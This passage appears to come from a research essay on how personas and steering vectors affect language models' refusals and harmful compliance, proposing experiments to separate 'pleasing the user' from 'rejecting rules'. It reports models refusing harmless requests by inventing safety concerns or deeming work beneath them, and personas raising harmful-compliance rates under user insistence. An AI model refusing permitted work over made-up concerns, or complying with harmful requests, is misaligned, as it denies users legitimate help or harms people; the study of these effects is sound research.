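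A model asked to play a hostile persona may also refuse a harmless question because it is still behaving like its usual assistant. When Gilg and colleagues asked the unsteered evil persona what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the role and answered with a defence of empathy. A count of refusals would not distinguish this from a refusal by an uncooperative villain, so anyone testing hostile personas on harmless requests would also have to read the reasons for refusal.

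Steering the ordinary assistant also produced refusals with opposite stated reasons. Strong steering against the preference vector made it refuse harmless requests by inventing safety concerns, while strong steering along the vector sometimes made it refuse work as beneath it. These refusals differ in more than politeness, because reassurance about safety might remove the first objection but would be irrelevant to the second.

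### What these results imply about wanting

Both explanations are easiest to state in terms of what the model wants. Gilg and colleagues define "preference" narrowly, as a reliable tendency to choose some tasks over others, which experiments can test. Their vector predicts these choices and changes with the persona, and adding it to a task's text can alter the choice. These results support talking about preferences in that sense, without assuming that the model feels anything.

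The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that a model complies because it wants the user's approval. A model might choose a task because it suits the character, because the instruction makes it prominent, or because it would please the user. The experiment varied the tasks and personas but not how much the user cared about the answer.

The vector also may not be what normally determines the choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, the model still made the same choice about 98% to 99% of the time. So adding a vector can change a choice that doesn't normally depend on it, and this could be true of an agreeableness vector too. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a preference vector predicted choices well, but steering with it had almost no effect on them.

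### Tests that would separate the explanations

None of these persona studies varied the user's insistence on a harmful request while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could make the request once, then repeat it with a polite message explaining how much the answer matters to the user. The useful quantity is the difference between the two personas' responses:

difference = (rise in ASR for the agreeable persona) − (rise in ASR for the disagreeable persona)

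Suppose insistence raised the agreeable persona's rate of harmful compliance from 10% to 30% and the disagreeable persona's from 40% to 42%. The first increase would be 18 points larger than the second. The disagreeable persona would still comply more often, but only the agreeable one would show a strong sign of complying to please. Each explanation could then be right about a different persona.

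The bullying study applied pressure to models with different personalities, but threats and insults can do more than show how much a user wants an answer. To separate the two explanations, a test would need the user to insist in a friendly way and add no new excuse for the request, since an excuse might change how harmful it seems. In another condition, the user could say they would be happy with a refusal. A model that complied to please the user should then refuse more often, while one that complied because it rejected rules would have little reason to change.

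Harmless requests have received more attention, but the evidence covers only the agreeable persona. *Persona Cartography* measured how often a more agreeable Llama refused them, and the result was evidence against the pleasing explanation. To test the rule-rejection explanation, researchers would need to measure the same refusals in a disagreeable model and count those made out of caution separately from those made out of spite.

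Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score could then show whether the personas comply despite registering the harm or fail to register it. With steering, the experimenter would need to check that the added vector didn't change the score merely by shifting every activation, for example by testing whether the scores for harmless requests changed by the same amount. A prompted persona avoids that problem, but its description would still come before the request and might affect the score, so harmless requests would be a useful control there too.
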